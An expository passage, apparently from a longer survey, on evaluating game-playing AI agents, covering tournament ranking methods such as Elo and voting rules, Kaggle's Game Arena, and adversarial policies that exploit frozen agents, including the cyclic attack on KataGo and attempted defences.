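The original StarSkirmish tournament had about 11,300 games. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) fitted Elo ratings to all of them, then converted each model's average rating into an expected win rate against 12 reference programs. Each pair of programs played only six games, so the result for any one pair is unreliable. A program that should win 60% of its games against another would fail to win the series 46% of the time. But each model wrote five programs, so two models met 150 times, enough to detect a ring of models in which each beats the next by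 a fairly wide margin.

The second version, described in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), dropped matches between the models' programs. They now play only a fixed set of ten human-written programs and three simple demonstration programs. A new model can enter without anyone replaying old games, and copies of one model cannot inflate another's score. However, as with SMAC, the table can no longer show cycles among the entrants, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

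GPT-6 Astra came first in the October 2026 results, but it won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written programs, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. It did so even though all 13 test opponents were available for practice during the hour, which means that scores partly measure preparation against known opponents. The models that practised most against strong opponents tended to score higher, but with nine models this is only a correlation.

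Three models scored between 37 and 39 out of 100, behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. To rank these three reliably, McPheeters would need more programs from each. More games between the existing programs would add little, because the same model can write both good and poor programs. The best and worst of Gemini 4 Argon's five programs were 18 points apart, which implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for the model's average.

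Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* reports 171 matches, 18 per system, which fits 19 systems each playing every other system once. Some of the systems are the same model at different thinking-time settings. Codex Astra, at its highest setting, won all 18 of its games. A system with a 90% chance of winning each game would do that about 15% of the time, so the result supports a clear lead over the average opponent but cannot confirm that Codex Astra is better than every opponent.

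The published win totals are enough to estimate how many rings the table contains, even without the individual results. Nineteen systems form 969 groups of three. In any group that isn't a ring, exactly one system beat the other two, and a system with w wins is in that position in w(w − 1)/2 groups. So:

Number of rings = 969 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

The top ten systems won 18, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 12, 11, 9 and 9 games, which account for 806 groups. The other nine share the remaining 42 wins, which account for another 78 to 128 groups, depending on how the wins are divided. The table therefore contains between 35 and 85 rings.

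If every game had been a coin toss, there would have been about 242 rings. The systems clearly differ in strength, but the 35 or more rings in the results could still be due to chance. Each pair played only one game, so a single upset can create a ring, and the data can't distinguish an upset from a style that reliably beats a stronger opponent.

Swerdlow suggests that some systems did better with less thinking because the game continues while they think. Codex 5.6 Sol won 13 games at medium effort and 11 at the highest setting, but Codex Astra won 16 at medium and 18 at the highest. A difference of two wins in 18 games could easily be due to chance.

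Codex often used a distinctive strategy of sending a worker across the map to attack the enemy's workers. Its opponents spent dozens of seconds working out how to respond while the rest of their base stood idle. The strategy works well only against opponents that stop acting while they think. Swerdlow judged that no system played above beginner level and that a beginner's rush with defensive towers would have beaten all of them. No human players took part, so this is an experienced observer's opinion rather than a measured result.

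### When the ranking method matters

Ranking methods can be compared directly on one set of independent entrants in the Concordia contest, which ran at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Twenty-five teams built agents for social situations in which players have partly shared and partly conflicting interests, such as haggling over prices or deciding whether to join a strike. Every agent used the same small language model, so the agents differed only in the code around it. The organisers tested the agents in situations and with partners that the teams had not seen.

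*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) ranked the entrants with Elo and three voting methods: Copeland, ranked pairs and repeated maximal lotteries. The same three agents were the top three under all four methods.

The agreement among the three voting methods adds little, because if three agents each beat every entrant outside the three head to head, all three methods must rank them at the top. Elo can rank them lower, so its agreement with the voting methods is more informative. It suggests that the leaders' wins were not an artefact of which situations or opponents appeared most often.

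The choice of ranking method matters more lower in the ranking, where agents are close together. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that tries to act rationally, and Smith and colleagues note that Elo is unstable when differences are small. Only the top few agents went on to the contest's final round (the paper gives the number as five in one place and six in another). Organisers who use such a cut-off should check the agents on either side of it with more than one method, even if the winner is clear.

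The contest also shows why it is useful to test agents in unfamiliar situations. Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in the practice situations than in the final evaluation, possibly because the teams had tailored the agents to the practice set.

### Kaggle's Game Arena

Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena in August 2025. It is the largest current attempt to run such tournaments continuously. It opened with a knockout chess event between eight language models, which Google treated as an exhibition. Google based the official ranking on matches between every pair of models.

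In a knockout tournament, the title can go to whichever player gets the easiest draw. Suppose A reliably beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three beat D. In a four-player knockout, the player who meets D in the semi-final always wins the title. For example, if A plays D, B beats C in the other semi-final and then loses to A in the final.

The launch announcement promised more than 100 matches per pair, but *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 chess games per pair, half with each colour. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 1297. That gap implies a 54% expected score for Pro against Flash, far too small an advantage to establish from 40 direct games. Both were nearly 300 points ahead of the next model. The ratings reflect the ability to produce legal moves as well as strategy, because a model receives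 no list of legal moves and loses the game after four illegal attempts at one move.

Among its other early games, Game Arena adjusts for luck in poker and for unequal roles in Werewolf. In two-player poker, each pair of models plays 10,000 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, which removes much of the luck. In Werewolf, eight players talk and vote while two of them secretly work against the rest. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate a separate contribution for each role from about 31,000 games. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that the same two Gemini models led the Werewolf ranking, which suggests that their lead in chess did not come only from chess-specific skills.

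By November 2026, Game Arena had ten games, and playing every pair equally often had become expensive. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe a scheduler that cuts back on pairs whose order already looks certain. It fits an Elo-type model to each game and computes a confidence for every pair:

q = Φ(|d| / √V)

Here d is the difference between the two fitted ratings, V is its estimated variance, and Φ turns the ratio into a probability using the bell curve. The pair keeps its full quota of matches up to a confidence of 0.95. Above that, the quota shrinks towards zero. The scheduler avoided 61.7% of the matches that full quotas would have required.

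The saving depends on the assumption that one rating per model describes the results. In the ring of three Go programs, Elo rates the policy version above the value version, which usually beats it. If all pairings played equally often, the scheduler's confidence in that wrong order would pass 0.95 after about 100 games per pairing, and it would begin to schedule fewer games between these two versions, even though their direct results contradict the ratings. Rowland and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by using only a pair's own results to rank that pair, but it needs many more games. Plomecka and colleagues present their confidence value only as a signal for scheduling. An evaluator who suspects a ring could keep a minimum number of games for every pair and compare the direct results with the ratings.

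## Opponents trained to find weaknesses

A tournament compares existing agents. To find out how badly one agent can lose, researchers freeze it so that it stops learning, then train a new opponent solely to beat it. This opponent is known as an adversarial policy, or "attacker" for short. AlphaStar's league used similar opponents, called exploiters, during training, but unlike a frozen agent, the league's main agents could learn from their losses.

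Freezing also makes the attacker's task easier. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, treat the frozen agent as part of the rules of the game:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(· | s)

In this equation, s is the situation, a is the attacker's action, b is the frozen agent's action and π is the frozen agent's fixed policy. T gives the probabilities of what happens next given both actions, and T′ gives them given only the attacker's action, with b chosen by π. This turns the two-player game into a one-player problem that standard reinforcement learning can handle.

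The attacker's gain is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, but a failed attack gives no upper bound. In a symmetric game without draws, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, if an attacker wins a share w of its games, the agent's exploitability is at least 2w − 1.

Suppose two agents each play nine tournament opponents and one attacker trained specifically against them:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
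|---|---|---|
| Win rate against each of the nine | 100% | 60% |
| Win rate against its own attacker | 0% | 40% |
| Average over all ten | 90% | 58% |
| Exploitability | 1 | At least 0.2 |

A is the better choice against opponents who know nothing about it, but B is safer against an opponent who has studied it. Adding copies of an opponent distorts A's average, as it distorts Elo. For example, nine more snapshots of A's attacker would cut A's average to 47% but leave its worst result at 0%.

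### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against the simulated wrestlers and soccer players that Bansal and colleagues had released, along with humanoid runners that had to get past a blocker. The attackers could play against a frozen agent as often as they liked but had no access to the inside of its network. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3% of the frozen agent's own training.

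The attacking blocker never stood up. It collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The attacking goalkeeper didn't stand up either. In humanoid sumo, where falling loses the match, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One wrestler fell over in 88% of its matches while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of its matches against two others, less often than normal opponents did.

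Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain these wins, because opponents that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of games in sumo and as blockers, though they won 30% to 50% as goalkeepers.

To find out how the blocker won, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner's win rates were:

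| | Normal blocker | Attacking blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner that sees the blocker | 53% | 14% |
| Masked runner | 22% | 99% |

The runner needs to see a normal blocker, but it does far better against the attacker when it can't see it. The attacker must therefore win mainly through what the runner sees rather than by getting in its way. Neither the sighted runner nor the blind one is better against both blockers. A runner that chose at random before each match whether to see the blocker, and saw it two-thirds of the time, would win about 43% of its matches against either.

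Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the runner's network when it faced a normal opponent. The attacker produced less typical activity than any other opponent they tested. They suspected that agents are easier to confuse when the attacker controls more of their inputs. The attack worked much better on humanoid wrestlers, which receive 24 numbers about the opponent's joints, than on four-legged ants, which receive 15. But ants are also harder to knock over, so this is weak evidence.

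Training the runner against the attacking blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. A runner that practised only against the attacker could no longer play well against a normal blocker, while one that practised against both lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%. New attackers trained by the same method beat both retrained runners at least as often as the original attacker had beaten the original runner. These attackers won by lying on the ground and tripping the runners, so the retraining had at least forced attackers to make contact.

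### The attack on KataGo

The simulated athletes were already clumsy, and stronger agents might not have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero.

The attackers needed more access than in the physical games. They could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but could not read its weights. The method adapts AlphaZero's training in three ways:

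1. The attacker plays against a frozen KataGo instead of itself, and learns only from its own moves.
2. During its tree search, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The cheap version assumes that KataGo plays without search, even when it does search.
3. It begins against an early KataGo snapshot. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later snapshot or to a KataGo that searches more.

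The last step helps because the attacker starts with random moves.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules, the attacker's stray stones stopped KataGo from counting most of its territory. People would normally remove such stones as dead, so these wins depended heavily on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

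Repeating the attack against this protected version produced a different strategy. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but doesn't do so in time. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

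This cyclic attack, so called because of the ring's shape, worked even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any human. Search effort is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions that the program examines per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

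The attacker used only 600 visits. KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.95 out of a possible 1 when it used 4,096 visits. This lower bound falls to 0.44 at 10 million visits, with a margin of error of about 0.25. More search helps, but at 10 million visits each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The attacker trained for 2,223 GPU days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor). Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's training, though a later estimate of KataGo's compute lowers the share to 10%. This is much less compute than building a rival program would take, but far more than the eight hours that were enough for the simulated athletes.

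### People and other programs

A person can learn the cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

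The trained attacker did worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search predicts KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicts the moves of other programs, whereas a person can adjust the trap. Even so, 6.1% is far more than would be expected from a player of its general standard against a superhuman program.

KataGo is not the only AlphaZero-style program that a trained opponent can beat. Wang and colleagues describe another research group's attack on a private copy of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the program played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move.

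### Why the attackers lose to amateurs

The cyclic attacker loses to most amateurs. Its plan works only if the opponent leaves the small inner group alone, and an ordinary player captures that group. KataGo almost never captured it in training, so the attacker did not learn how to respond. Increasing the attacker's search beyond 600 visits did not help, which also suggests that it depends on one particular mistake by its opponent.

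The result is a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for such a cycle, because a player that beat KataGo by being better at Go would not have exposed a specific weakness. They see the cycle as evidence against the claim that cycles become rarer among the strongest players.

A single attacker can badly distort a ranking. Suppose a table contains only KataGo, the attacker and one amateur who always loses to KataGo and always beats the attacker. If the attacker beats KataGo 97% of the time, Elo puts all three within about 15 points of one another, and Nash averaging ties them exactly. Adding more ordinary players restores KataGo's lead under Elo, but under Nash averaging KataGo would still only tie with the attacker and the best ordinary player.

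### Defences and renewed attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings of this kind, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each:

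- **Known positions:** KataGo's own training on hand-made examples of the attack.
- **Repeated attack and defence:** nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo.
- **A different network:** a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view from small neighbourhoods.

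All three lost to new cyclic attackers. The table gives the attackers' win rates, including earlier results from Wang and colleagues:

| Frozen program | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
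| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

Each attacker had a different training schedule, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat. The last share is large because the transformer program had little training and the attacker's total includes the compute used to train the original attacker it started from. Adapting that attacker took about 410 GPU days, less than the 563 used to train the program.

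The nine rounds protected the program against known attacks. At moderate search, each new version beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. But a new attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions, and had less than 5% as much training as the program, won 81% of its games at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the hardened version, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

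Most of the successful attacks still captured a ring. The attacks differed in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human defender. The programs had apparently learned from the training how to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

One attacker used a different attack, setting up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, apparently to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. This "gift" attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits per move but worked less well against deeper search. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game that Pelrine won against the same network when KataGo was limited to one visit per move. It describes the technique as hard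 for people to learn.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, had suggested that the weakness arises because a convolutional network learns to use local clues to judge whether a group is safe, and these clues fail on a large ring. That cannot be the whole explanation if a transformer has the same weakness. The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program without adaptation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since an opponent with the same weakness is unlikely to exploit it. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

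Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method that uses less computation. It looks for situations that an agent handles badly, and it does not train an opponent to find them. Such situations could be useful for training, but they are weaker evidence that an agent can be exploited, because an opponent may be unable to bring them about in a real game.

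### Does the weakness remain?

Networks that combine convolutional and transformer layers look more promising. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two and trained the network on human games. On 24 games by the original cyclic attacker, the attack's success rate was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. The mixed network also played better in general. But these games came from a known attacker, and Tseng and colleagues found known attacks easy to defend against. Researchers would need to train a new attacker against the mixed network to find out whether the weakness was gone or had changed form.

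KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026, according to AI Sensei, a Go analysis service. The new networks are stronger in ordinary play, but Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that a transformer alone will remove the weakness. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups as difficult for Go programs.

The former world number one Ke Jie said in a 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described playing chaotic moves that the program follows passively until it collapses, and said this works even after giving the program nine stones. His description resembles Pelrine's wins, but it is a remark, not a recorded match against a 2026 network.

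### Average and worst-case strength

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts that head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and took the match 2–1.

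One of the world's best players needed two extra stones to compete with KataGo in ordinary play, while Pelrine could give an earlier version nine extra stones and still win. A single rating can't account for both results. KataGo's average strength against people who play normal Go is superhuman, but its worst-case strength, against someone who knew the trap, was at that time below that of an amateur who would have recognized the trap.

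Tseng and colleagues propose a worst-case standard. A program is "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses the moment, so the person doesn't have to predict when the program will fail. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur could stop the cyclic attacks practically every time by capturing the inner group.

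This standard is arguably too demanding. Every imperfect player loses to some strategy, and nobody can freeze a human champion and play millions of practice games against them. A champion who lost to a ring once would also watch for it in the next game. These points explain why an attack on KataGo exists, but not why it is simple enough for people to learn, or why it still worked after KataGo had trained on examples of it for more than a year.

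Despite these losses, AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol and KataGo's results against professionals remain good evidence that such programs choose better moves than people in the positions that normally arise. Those results did not show that people could never beat the programs, because the human players had not had the chance to search a fixed copy for weaknesses.

Greater average strength does not reliably improve worst-case strength. The cyclic attacker still won most of its games when KataGo used 10 million visits instead of 4,096, about 2,400 times as much search. Tseng and colleagues suggest comparing such results with how fast a program's win rate rises, as its search increases, against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. By that test, extra search helped all the defended programs much less against the strongest attackers than in ordinary play.

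An evaluator can report the two kinds of strength separately, with a rating for ordinary opponents and a win rate for the best attacker found. The win rate means little without details of how much the attacker was trained, what access it had to the program, and how much search the program used. If no attacker won more than 5% of games, the program could be robust, or the attackers could have had too little training.

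The figure also applies only to an agent that stays frozen. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, as well as training methods such as PSRO that might find these attacks before anyone else does. An attacker's win rate against one version of the program would then no longer be enough to predict how well it would do against the next.
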